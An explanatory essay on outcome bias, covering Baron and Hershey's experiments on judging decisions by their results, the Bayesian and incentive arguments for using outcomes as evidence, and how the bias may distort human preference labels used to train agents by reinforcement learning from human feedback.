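# Outcome bias: judging decisions by how they turned out, and what it does to human labels of agent behaviour

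## Decisions, outcomes and luck, and how people label agent behaviour

Outcome bias occurs when a decision's result affects how people rate the decision's quality, even though they already have all the information the decision maker had. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, using stories about physicians and gamblers, for example. Outcome bias is now also a question in machine learning, because some algorithms learn what an agent (a program or robot that acts in an environment) should do from people who watch pairs of short recordings and say which is better, and a recording may end well or badly partly by chance.

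Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe a simple game in which this can happen. A vehicle drives across a grid towards a red marker. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the marker adds 50 points and ends the game. A vehicle that enters a tunnel comes out of a different one, which the game picks at random with equal probability. One tunnel has a sheep on top, and coming out of it subtracts 50 points and ends the game.

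Suppose two vehicles stand on the same square beside a tunnel, 30 moves by road from the marker. The tunnel has three possible exits. One is a single move from the marker, one is four moves away, and one has the sheep. Both vehicles go in. One comes out next to the marker and finishes with 48 points. The other hits the sheep and finishes with −51. A person watches both recordings and must say which vehicle behaved better.

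Both vehicles did the same thing, so the 99-point difference between their final scores came entirely from chance. Entering the tunnel was a small mistake, because the road gives 50 − 30 = 20 points for certain, while the tunnel gives 48, 45 or −51 with equal chances, which averages 14, or 6 points less than the road.

### Decision quality and what the judge knows

Decision quality means how good a choice was given the options, probabilities and stakes known when the decision maker made it. In the game, it is judged by comparing 14 with 20, so it is the same for both vehicles. This is an old idea among decision analysts. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the decision researcher Edwards, who argued that every real decision is a bet, so "evaluating it as good or not must depend on the stakes and the odds". They also quote Antoine Arnauld, who complained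 in 1662 that when chance spoils the result, people blame someone who acted as wisely as circumstances allowed.

A tally of results can therefore be a poor measure of a decision maker. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that results usually depend on how some uncertainty resolves, which the decision maker does not control. Results measure decision quality directly only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. An experiment can separate decision quality from results by design. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) built 256 artificial worlds in which an agent had a choice of two tools with recorded reliabilities. It scripted an earlier run to use either the more reliable tool or the less reliable one, and then assigned success or failure. The recorded reliabilities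 showed whether the decision was good, even when a good decision failed or a bad one succeeded.

Outside such worlds, the judge and the decision maker often know different things. Baron and Hershey sort information about possible outcomes and their probabilities by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time, judge information is what only the judge knows later, and joint information is what both know.

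One of their cases illustrates this sorting. A 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the story, and the man dies in the other.

The pain, the two life expectancies and the 8% are joint information, since both the physician and the reader have them. The result is judge information. The story contains no actor information, because Baron and Hershey wanted readers to have everything relevant that the physician had. They chose the 8% figure after pilot tests to make the choice look difficult, but surgery has the better expected result if the life expectancy of 70 applies to those who survive it. The man would then live another 0.92 ×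 15 = 13.8 years on average with surgery, against 10 without it, and would have less pain. A patient who dreads dying at 55 might still refuse, but the man's death doesn't change this calculation.

If the story left out the 8% and only the physician knew it, the figure would be actor information. The death would then give the reader some evidence that the risk was high, and so perhaps that the physician accepted too much of it. Baron and Hershey allow this inference. They write that if we know only that a decision ended in an accident, it is reasonable to suspect at first that someone decided badly. They therefore use the term "outcome bias" only when no actor information remains for the outcome to reveal.

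### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing that the patient died can lower a reader's rating of the physician in two ways. The reader may decide that death was always more likely than the physician thought, and blame the physician for taking so large a risk. The outcome then affects the rating indirectly, by changing the reader's estimate of the risk. Or the reader may still believe the risk was 8% and give a lower rating anyway because the man died. Baron and Hershey set out to find this second, direct effect.

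Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overestimate how probable it was beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and some were told which of four outcomes had occurred. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told that an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than students who were told nothing, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

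Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants, while studies from 2024 and 2025 found no effect. Both of the later studies added a measure of depressive symptoms and may share a sample, so perhaps they should not count as two separate failures. The definition has changed little. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) emphasises people's failure to notice how much an event has changed their view of the world.

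The two biases can combine to push a rating further than either would alone. Baron and Hershey stated the odds, which keeps the outcome from changing a judge's estimate of the probability, provided the judge believes the figure. They concede that some judges may not. Someone labelling the two vehicles could make the same two errors. After watching a vehicle hit the sheep, a labeller might decide that the tunnel was very dangerous, or might remember that two exits in three were safe and still rate the vehicle lower.

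### States, actions, rewards and segments

The vehicles come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to collect as much reward as it can. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, which in the game is mainly the square the vehicle occupies. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as driving one square east. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, such as −1 for an ordinary move or a large positive number for reaching the marker. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training an agent means adjusting its policy to increase the total reward.

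Each step from one state to the next is a transition. Transitions on the road are deterministic because driving east always moves the vehicle one square east. The tunnel has the only stochastic transition in the game, where the same action from the same state can lead to different next states by chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a version of the theory in which the reward for a step can depend on the next state as well as on the state and the action, so entering the tunnel can earn −1 or −51, depending on the exit.

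The value of a state is the total future reward expected from it if the agent acts optimally from there on. The starting square in the example is worth 20 points, because taking the road is the best plan available, and the exit beside the marker is worth 49. The lucky vehicle moved from a state worth 20 to one worth 49 by taking an action worth only 14.

A segment is a short stretch of an agent's behaviour, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. A segment of three steps contains four states and three actions. Segments contain no rewards, so the labeler, the person who compares two segments, sees what happened but no score.

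The scores are missing because often nobody can write them down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A robot trained on a simple approximation often gets a high reward without doing what anyone wanted. The paper's method only needs people to recognise a well-scrambled egg, which they can do.

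### From choices to a reward function

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a labeler saw two clips of one to two seconds each and picked the better one, called a tie, or answered "can't tell". Labelers took three to five seconds per answer on average. The algorithm counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "can't tell" answers. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips.

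The next task is to find a reward function that would explain the choices. The algorithm starts with a provisional function, in this case a neural network, which assigns a number to every step. Adding up the numbers along segment A gives its score S(A), and segment B gets S(B) in the same way. A logistic formula then turns the difference between the scores into the probability that a labeler picks A:

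P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(A) − S(B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Chess's Elo system similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to estimate how likely the stronger one is to win. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

To fit the function, the algorithm takes the probability that the formula gave to the labeler's actual choice in each pair, and computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. If the formula gave A 73% and the labeler picked A, the penalty is 0.31. If the labeler picked B, it is 1.31. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the total penalty. Steps that often appear in chosen segments tend to gain value, and steps that often appear in rejected ones tend to lose it. To allow for human carelessness, Christiano and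 colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a labeler answers at random.

The agent meanwhile trains on the fitted rewards as if they were real ones. As its behaviour changes, it produces new segments, labelers compare some of those, and the fit is updated. Collecting labels throughout training matters, because when Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. When labels kept arriving during training, 700 were enough to come close to ordinary training with the true reward on a set of simulated robot tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

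Researchers still use this recipe widely. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes it for agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model (a program that handles both images and text) replaces the human labeler and judges a simulated robotic arm.

The logistic formula is a preference model, an assumed formula for the probability that a labeler prefers one segment to another. It assumes that people lean towards the segment with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think that assumption is wrong. They point out that such a sum can favour a poor action with a lucky result, like buying a lottery ticket that wins, and they propose a model that scores the choices in a segment instead. The label itself can't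 show which model is right, because it records which segment the person picked but not the reason.

### Three views of the lucky vehicle

Suppose a labeler picks the vehicle that ended up beside the marker. On one view, this is an error, because information that arrives after a decision has no bearing on the decision's quality. Baron and Hershey hold this view, but the students in their experiment rated the bypass decision higher when the man lived. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of that experiment with 692 people.

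Others regard outcomes as legitimate evidence about decisions, because a judge seldom knows everything the decision maker knew. Hershey and Baron (1992) themselves examined when such judgments are justified, in *Judgment by outcomes*. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, they complained that existing research had failed to show that judging by outcomes is a bias. Philosophers have since joined the debate. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* responds to Hedden, who argues that the evidence for hindsight bias is largely misguided.

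The remaining view is that a label should be based on results, in which case the labeler who picked the lucky vehicle did the job correctly. Christiano and colleagues gave their labelers this kind of instruction, telling them to select the clip "in which better things happen".

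## The case that judging a decision by its outcome is an error

The idea that a decision should not be judged by its results is much older than the experiments on it. In Herodotus's history (1920 translation), an adviser to the Persian king Xerxes argues that a good plan is no less good if it fails by chance, and that a bad planner who gets lucky has won "only a prize of chance". In *The Art of Conjecturing* (1713), the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli listed the same idea among the rules that prudent people follow under uncertainty. In his example, a gambler who sets out to throw three sixes with the first roll of three dice acts foolishly even if he wins.

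The chance of three sixes is 1 in 216. Bernoulli doesn't mention the stakes, but they matter too. A bet that costs one coin and pays 1,000 for a win is worth taking, at least for someone who can spare the coin, but the same bet isn't worth taking if a win pays 50. The gambler has to decide before the dice land, so how they land has no bearing on whether the bet was worth taking.

Baron and Hershey argue that a friend advising the gambler beforehand could mention the odds, the stakes and the option of not playing, but not how the dice would fall. A fact that nobody could have used when choosing doesn't make the choice better or worse. The outcome by itself would affect the quality of a decision only if the decision maker could foresee it.

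So if a judge rates the lucky vehicle in the driving game above the unlucky one, at least one of the two ratings must be wrong. A researcher can therefore detect the error without knowing the correct rating, which is useful for cases like the bypass operation, where reasonable people disagree about how good the decision was.

People often call a decision right when it works out, which makes the point easy to miss. In *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, Peterson calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the decision maker does what there is most reason to do at the time. He calls King Carl of Sweden's attack on a Russian army at Narva in 1700 right but irrational. Carl had 8,000 troops against an army about ten times as large and little to gain from victory, but a blizzard blinded the Russians and the Swedes won in under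 two hours.

By these definitions, entering the tunnel was irrational for both vehicles, but it was right for the one that came out beside the marker. The objection to judging by outcome applies only when a labeler is trying to judge the choice.

### Objections from people who care about results

Decision analysts, who help organisations with hard choices, also have practical reasons for ignoring results. In *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, McNamee and Celona (2008) define a good decision as one that is logically consistent with the decision maker's alternatives, information and values. They point out that results may take years to arrive. People also usually can't see what the rejected option would have led to, so even after a good result they can't tell whether another choice would have been better. A company that promotes people for good results discourages them from taking any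 risk, unless the results will come only in the distant future.

Managers often object that in the real world only results count. McNamee and Celona largely accept this for routine operational decisions, which involve so little uncertainty that a bad result usually means someone decided badly or didn't follow through. They reject it for decisions where chance plays a large part.

McNamee and Celona reply to another objection, that nobody can make a good decision with inadequate information. They say that waiting for more information is itself an option, which takes money and time, and that some uncertainties resolve only when the results arrive. The bypass patient faces such an uncertainty, since nothing in the story would tell him beforehand whether he is one of the 8% who die.

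Their definition does seem lenient towards people with bad information. Peterson describes how Columbus sailed west believing that East India was 2,300 miles away, when the true distance was about 12,200 miles and no ship of the time could have carried enough provisions. The voyage may have been consistent with what Columbus believed. But some contemporaries already thought the earth was larger, so a critic could have attacked his estimate without knowing how the voyage turned out.

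The standard advice is still not to judge decisions by their outcomes. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) classes doing so as a cognitive bias and notes that poker players disparagingly call it "resulting".

Outcomes can still be useful evidence for later decisions. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black. Each card is some evidence about the mix, and so about what to bet on next time. With an ordinary deck, where the player puts each card back and reshuffles, the player learns nothing that would help with the next bet. In both cases, the card drawn doesn't change how good the earlier bet was.

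### Two experiments with medical decisions

Researchers knew by the 1980s that people judge others more harshly after a bad result. Walster (1966) found that people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Mitchell and Kalb (1981) asked nurses about colleagues who had made mistakes such as leaving a bed railing down, and the nurses' judgments of responsibility depended on whether the patient fell out.

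Baron and Hershey thought such findings left the question open. "Responsible" can mean "deserving of punishment", and there are reasons to punish people more when they cause more harm. For example, the harm may be a clue to how negligent they were. A fall might also be a sign that the patient had been restless, which the nurse could have noticed. Baron and Hershey therefore stated the probabilities in their stories and asked about the quality of the thinking behind each decision.

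In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable). Zero meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Each student read both versions of the bypass story, far apart in the questionnaire. The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, students rated the decision 0.70 higher on average when the outcome was good (p < .001). In many pairs, they rated both versions the same, and several said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

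The largest gaps came from two pairs for which simple arithmetic gives the correct rating. A physician must find out which of two equally likely diseases a patient has. Treatment always cures disease A but cures disease B only one time in three. Test 1 identifies A in 92% of the patients who have it and B in 80%. Test 2 identifies A in 86% and B in 98%. If a patient with the wrong diagnosis stays ill, the chance of a cure is:

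- with test 1, ½ × (0.92 + 0.80 ÷ 3) = 59.3%
- with test 2, ½ × (0.86 + 0.98 ÷ 3) = 59.3%

Neither test is better, so choosing test 1 deserves a zero. When the patient recovered, the students rated the choice close to that, at −0.07 in one pair and −0.22 in the other. When treatment failed, they rated it −1.30 and −1.35, so the error in these cases was excessive harshness after failure. In one pair, the test had pointed to disease B, whose treatment usually fails. Failure was therefore only weak evidence that the test had been wrong, but the students still marked the choice down by more than a point.

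Not every pair showed a gap. Ratings of a decision to order a useless test for a foot infection averaged 1.15 when the infection cleared up and 1.20 when it didn't.

A student might also suspect that physicians know things that the story leaves out. In versions where the patient made the decision, the gap was 0.48, compared with 0.80 where a physician did. The outcome still affected the ratings when no expert was involved, but this suspicion may explain part of the larger gap.

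Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed a significant outcome bias. Four students said they had ignored the outcomes, but each had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. This supports the case that outcome bias is an error, because these students broke a rule they themselves accepted. However, eight is a very small group and 20 is a small sample, which is one reason to want a replication like *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

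The second experiment tested a possible explanation. A death on the operating table draws attention to the risk of surgery, and that risk may stay prominent in readers' minds even when they try to imagine not knowing the result. If so, knowing the outcome should change how important people think each argument is.

Another 41 students rated decisions on a wider scale, from −30 to 30. They also rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision, such as the argument that an operation might kill the patient, which would be worse than ten more years in pain. They then rated how desirable those ten years would be, on a scale where death from surgery was 0 and successful surgery was 100. Someone swayed by a successful outcome might give more weight to the chance of a cure, or rate ten years in pain as less desirable.

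Good outcomes again raised the ratings of decisions, by about 5 points when a physician chose the surgery and 4 points when a patient did. The students' views of the arguments and of the ten painful years also shifted in the predicted direction for the physicians' decisions, but neither shifted significantly for the patients' decisions, and Baron and Hershey could not explain why. Since outcomes affected both sets of ratings, they concluded that attention to particular arguments could not fully explain the effect.

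Some cases in this experiment concerned a woman with a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the probability was at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women like her, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test positive, and so would 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result would mean a 40 in 230 chance of cancer, or 17%, which is below the threshold for treatment. The X-ray had costs and risks and could not usefully change the plan, so skipping it was the better decision.

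The students thought the opposite, rating doing the X-ray positively and skipping it negatively. But they rated skipping it −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she had cancer. The outcome still influenced their ratings even though they had misjudged the decision.

### Gambles and winnings that nobody collected

A student might doubt that the physicians in these stories had only a few percentages to go on. Baron and Hershey's third experiment used gambles instead. Forty students read about people choosing between two options, for example a man who could have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Baron and Hershey said that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the decision maker knew nothing relevant beyond what the students knew. They also revealed what the rejected option would have paid.

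The table shows the average ratings that Baron and Hershey report, again on a scale from −30 to 30.

| Safer option | Riskier option | Took the risk and won | Took the risk and lost | Played safe, risk would have lost | Played safe, risk would have won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 15.1 | 9.3 |
| 25% chance of $200 | 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
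| $100 for certain | 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 18.1 | 12.4 |
| $20 for certain | 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 14.6 | 8.7 |

In the second row, the person who took the safer option won the $200.

On average, decisions to take a risk scored 9.91 points higher when they turned out well. This is strong evidence for outcome bias, because the result of spinning a fair wheel gives no information about the person who bet on it.

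The two right-hand columns are stranger because they cover cases where the man took the certain money, so the wheel couldn't affect what he received. The students still rated taking a certain $200 about 6 points lower when the wheel would have paid $300 than when it would have paid nothing. Across all four gambles, the average difference was 5.03 points. The students can't simply have confused a good result with a good decision here. They seem to have compared the man's result with what the other option would have paid. Economists had proposed something similar in regret theory, in which people choose partly by imagining how they would feel if the option they rejected turned out better.

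The students' ratings depended on both the choice and its outcome. In all three choices with a certain prize, they gave a higher rating to someone who took it and missed out on a larger sum than to someone who gambled and won. In two of the three, the gamble had the same average payoff as the certain prize, so the students probably disliked the risk.

When Baron and Hershey checked again, actual wins and losses changed the importance students gave to different arguments, but what the rejected option would have paid had no significant effect. Neither kind of outcome significantly changed how desirable students thought the prizes were.

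### Predicting competence and trusting someone with money

People sometimes say "bad decision" when they only mean that something turned out badly, so the students might have misunderstood the question. In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to predict how competent each physician would be at making decisions, as if patients were going to use the predictions to choose a physician. They told the students that hospital staff carried out the procedures, that the physician had no control over which staff member it was, and that no further relevant information existed. They also left out any rating of a decision or prediction of competence if the student who gave it thought outcomes should count towards it.

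Good outcomes still raised the ratings of decisions by 2.90 points on the scale from −30 to 30, and predicted competence by 3.41 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The two effects tended to occur in the same students, with a correlation of .85.

The competence result is less solid than that average suggests. More than half of the average gap comes from one of the six pairs of stories, in which one study put the risk of dying from heart surgery at 12% and another put it at 4%. In that pair, physicians whose patients survived averaged 77.8 for competence, and those whose patients died averaged 66.2. In the other five pairs the gap averaged less than 2 points, and in one of them it was slightly reversed. Baron and Hershey found no significant difference between stories with disputed risks and stories with agreed ones, so the large gap may be partly due to chance.

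In the first four experiments, each student judged the same decision with both a good and a bad outcome, which might have suggested to them that the outcome was supposed to matter. The fifth experiment avoided this by showing each student only one set of outcomes. The participants were 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. They imagined a partner who would choose gambles for both of them, with equal winnings for each. They then said whether they would let this partner make two more choices if they received $5 for agreeing, then $3, and so on down to paying $5 themselves. They answered the same questions again after reading about the partner's choices. The change in the number of "yes" answers measured whether they had become more or less willing to let the partner decide.

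The partner had chosen between two decks of cards. A red card paid each of them $20 and a black card paid nothing. One deck had 26 cards of each colour. Nobody knew the mix in the other, the "mystery deck". The partner tried one deck and then the other, and either won both times or lost both times.

When the mystery deck came first, the losing partner had decided better. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck suggests that it has more red cards than black. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next card is red (after returning the first and reshuffling) rises to about two in three after a red card and falls to about one in three after a black one. A partner who had lost was therefore right to switch to the deck with even odds, while a partner who had won should have stayed with the mystery deck.

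The students still trusted the winner more. After the winning partner's choices, 13 students became more willing to let the partner decide and 1 became less willing. After the losing partner's choices, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The pattern was similar when the ordinary deck came first. After wins, 5 students became more willing and none became less willing, while after losses, 2 became more willing and 8 became less willing. The other 67 students did not change their answers.

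Only a few students mentioned that the partner could learn from the mystery deck, so the result doesn't show that students recognised the better decision and then ignored it. Many criticised the partner for choosing that deck, especially when the partner had lost. Since winning partners had chosen the same deck, this gives some support to the idea that outcomes direct attention to certain arguments.

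Baron and Hershey also asked the students what they thought of the partner as a decision maker. All but 23 answered "average". Among the 23, those who had read about wins gave 6 ratings above average and 4 below, while those who had read about losses gave 2 above and 11 below. Since 44 students had changed their willingness to let the partner decide, at least 21 of them must have done so while still calling the partner average.

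### Why outcomes might sway people

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people apply a useful rule too widely. They may learn to treat a bad outcome as a sign of a bad decision, perhaps from seeing others punished for bad luck, and keep doing so even when they have all the relevant facts. Baron and Hershey think this is usually harmless, but less so in a malpractice suit or an election.

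Some students in the fourth experiment defended such a rule, writing that an outcome indicates how well someone decided. A fixed habit would also explain why students who rejected the rule went on using it, and why the effect appeared even with a roulette wheel. But none of the five experiments tested how people acquire the rule, or whether the effect is larger in people who rely more on the rule. Habit also doesn't obviously explain the effect of winnings that people missed, since the man with $200 had no bad outcome to explain.

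The experiments tested the attention explanation more directly. The results supported it for surgery that physicians chose and for money that people actually won or lost, but not for surgery that patients chose, the X-ray, or what a rejected gamble would have paid. A test with about 40 people could miss a small effect, so attention may play some part in those cases too.

The remaining explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. Langer (1975) found that people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked the number themselves. One of Baron and Hershey's students wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This would explain the competence predictions and the card experiment, where the questions were about future decisions and a lucky partner would be worth having. It fits the earlier experiments less well, because they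 asked about the thinking behind a decision already made. Baron and Hershey did not test this explanation directly. In the card experiment, only one student who showed the bias mentioned the outcome as a reason, writing of the partner, "She still beat the odds".

Other students seemed to think that judging by outcomes was acceptable because it was unavoidable. One wrote that respect for a doctor is personal, so "should" doesn't apply.

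### Whether the students believed what they read

Besides doubting the stated odds, some students may have doubted that they knew everything relevant that the decision maker knew, as Baron and Hershey admit. A student who read that the patient died might have lowered the rating because they suspected, despite what the story said, that the physician had missed a warning sign. Baron and Hershey would still call the rating biased if the student had no good reason to doubt the story. But the mistake would be a false belief about what the physician knew, rather than a failure to separate luck from quality.

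Disbelief may have increased the effect in the medical stories, but it is a poor explanation for the ratings of the gamblers. Among the three experiments that used the scale from −30 to 30, the roulette wheel produced the largest effect, 9.91 points, compared with roughly 4 to 5 points for surgery in the second experiment. If disbelief were the main cause, the effect should have been smallest with the roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. The effect on decision ratings was only 2.90 points in the fourth experiment, where Baron and Hershey gave the most explicit assurances that the physician knew nothing more. Those assurances may have removed some disbelief, but Baron and Hershey also excluded students who thought outcomes should count, which could have reduced the effect by itself.

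## The case that outcomes are legitimate evidence about decisions

A police officer and his partner approached a car whose passenger fitted the description of a man who had just robbed a nearby store. The officer ordered the two men three times to raise their hands. The driver then reached into his coat, and the officer shot him dead. The driver had no weapon. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a US appeals court had to decide whether the lack of a weapon was relevant to whether the officer had acted reasonably. The majority held that it was not, because jurors should not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenting judges thought that knowing the driver was unarmed could help a jury decide how he had moved and whether to believe the officer.

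*Hindsight Evidence*, a law review essay that discusses the case, argues that courts should consider such facts more often than they do. The officer saw the movement, but jurors had only his account of it, which other witnesses disputed. A man without a gun seems less likely to move as if he were drawing one, so the absence of a gun is some evidence about what the officer saw.

Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful evidence about a decision when the decision maker has a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew, or when the judge has little other information. Zakay (1984) found that managers used good outcomes as one criterion for evaluating other managers' decisions. Baron and Hershey call this perfectly reasonable if the other managers knew things that their evaluators didn't.

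### How far a result should move a judge

Suppose sound decisions of some kind succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. A judge who knows nothing else about a particular decision thinks it is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Out of 100 such decisions, 45 of the 50 sound ones succeed, as do 30 of the 50 unsound ones. So 45 of the 75 successes come from sound decisions, and a success should raise the judge's confidence that the decision was sound from 50% to 60%. Only 5 of the 25 failures come from sound decisions, so a failure should lower it to 20%.

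Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same answers. The judge multiplies the prior odds that the decision was sound by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the decision was sound divided by its probability if the decision was unsound. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 for a success and 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25 for a failure. *Hindsight Evidence* uses this ratio as its test of relevance. An outcome is evidence about a decision whenever the ratio differs from one, although a single outcome rarely settles whether the decision was sound.

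In this example, a failure changes the judge's confidence that the decision was sound more than a success does, because most decisions succeed whether or not they are sound. For long shots, a success would change it more. If sound decisions succeeded 10% of the time and unsound ones 2%, a success would raise the judge's confidence from 50% to 83%, while a failure would lower it only to 48%.

The judge's other knowledge also matters. The table uses the same 90% and 60% success rates but varies how confident the judge was before learning the result.

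| Confidence that the decision was sound | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 80% | 86% | 50% |
| 95% | 97% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the judge can see that the decision was sound. Ten in every hundred sound decisions still fail, but because the judge already knows this one was sound, its failure shouldn't change the judgment. The outcome also shouldn't change the judgment of a decision known to be unsound. Someone who accepts the Bayesian argument for using outcomes therefore has to agree with Baron and Hershey about cases where the judge knows everything relevant.

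It also follows that a study can't establish a bias just by showing that people rate successful decisions higher. This supports Hershey and Baron's 1992 complaint that earlier research had not shown a bias. Lipshitz replied that the complaint rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that because bad decisions lead to failure, a decision that led to failure was bad. Lipshitz added that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

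Treating failure as proof that a decision was unsound would be a fallacy, but the calculation above assumes only that unsound decisions fail more often than sound ones. In the 95% row, failure should make a judge less confident in the decision, but a judge who concluded that it was unsound would be wrong 83% of the time.

### Learning from outcomes when nothing is hidden

Bronfman argues in *Rationality in Hindsight* that an outcome can be evidence about the quality of someone's reasoning even when the judge has exactly the same information as that person. In his example, a fan has read everything about whether a basketball player will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami. The fan thinks, without being sure, that the evidence favours Cleveland, but the player chooses Miami. Bronfman argues that the fan now has some reason to think the evidence favoured Miami all along.

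His argument starts from the way people defer to experts. If a better reasoner with the same evidence expected Miami, the fan should think Miami more likely. Ideal reasoning deserves at least as much deference as any expert, so the fan should also think Miami more likely if ideal reasoning would have favoured it. The move to Miami is then evidence that ideal reasoning would have favoured Miami, by the same rule that makes a fever evidence of flu.

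Bronfman supports this with a case of two self-described experts who have the same data, one of whom reasons well and one badly. If one keeps predicting correctly while the other does no better than chance, people gradually become confident about which is the real expert. Even the first correct prediction must therefore have been slight evidence of who that was.

Bronfman allows exceptions, including any case where a person should already be certain what the evidence supports. This limits how far the argument can defend the students who marked down the physician after the bypass patient died. They knew that 8% of patients die from the operation. That risk is the same whether operating was wise or foolish, so the likelihood ratio is one and the death is not evidence either way. A student might still be unsure how to weigh years of pain against the risk of death, but Baron and Hershey point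 out that an outcome gives no information about what the decision maker valued.

The argument is stronger when people aren't told the odds and must estimate them from complicated evidence, as the fan did and as most real decisions require.

### Paying for results when effort is hidden

Rewarding good results can also be worthwhile because it encourages care, even if it doesn't help identify who decided well. Suppose an employer can't see whether a worker takes care over a project. The project succeeds 90% of the time with care and 60% without, and the worker dislikes taking care as much as losing $30. On a flat wage, a worker who values only money and comfort has no reason to take care. If the employer offers a bonus for success, care raises the chance of getting it by 30 percentage points, so any bonus over $100 makes care worthwhile.

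A careful worker will still miss the bonus one time in ten through bad luck. The employer may be quite sure the worker was careful, since the bonus made care the better option, but should still withhold the money. If the employer paid after every failure that looked like bad luck, the next worker would have no reason to take care. Withholding the bonus therefore doesn't mean the employer thinks the worker was careless.

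This arrangement raises the firm's wage costs. *Don't punish yourself for bad luck*, an online essay on the economics of such contracts, explains that a worker with an uncertain income needs a higher average wage to make the job worth taking. If the extra cost is large enough, the firm may give up on securing high effort.

An employer who can watch the worker does better to pay for care directly, so that pay doesn't depend on luck. More generally, under the informativeness principle, which comes from a 1979 paper by Bengt Holmström, pay should depend on a measure only if it adds information about effort to what the employer's other measures already provide. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) cites the same paper for the result that when effort is observable, paying by outcomes shares risk badly and weakens the incentive to work hard. Both the incentive argument and the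 Bayesian one therefore support using outcomes only when something important is hidden.

### What people infer when they can't see the choice

If people who judge decisions by outcomes are drawing sensible inferences, they should give outcomes about as much weight as Bayes' rule implies when they can't see the decision, and ignore outcomes when they can. Economists have tested both predictions.

In *By chance or by choice?*, Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2021) tested the first half with 282 participants, mostly students at the University of Melbourne. One member of each group of three chose an investment for everyone. One option cost the chooser 250 of their 300 tokens and succeeded 75% of the time, while the other cost 50 and succeeded 25% of the time. The group shared the returns equally, so a selfish chooser would take the cheaper option.

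The other members never saw the choice. They estimated the probability that the chooser had picked the expensive option, then estimated it again for the case where the investment succeeded and the case where it failed. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a small prize.

By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after a success and 25% after a failure. The equation Erkal and colleagues fitted to the answers implies that the average participant would move to about 70% and 26%. People therefore drew roughly the right conclusion from failures but gave too little credit for successes. This was driven by participants who took the cheap option when it was their turn to choose, perhaps because they assumed others would do the same. A second, online experiment found a similar pattern among people who judged but never chose.

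These estimates leave out about a quarter of the participants, who often revised their beliefs in the wrong direction or never revised them. Including them weakens the average response to outcomes, so the experiment provides no evidence that people generally infer too much from outcomes when the choice is hidden.

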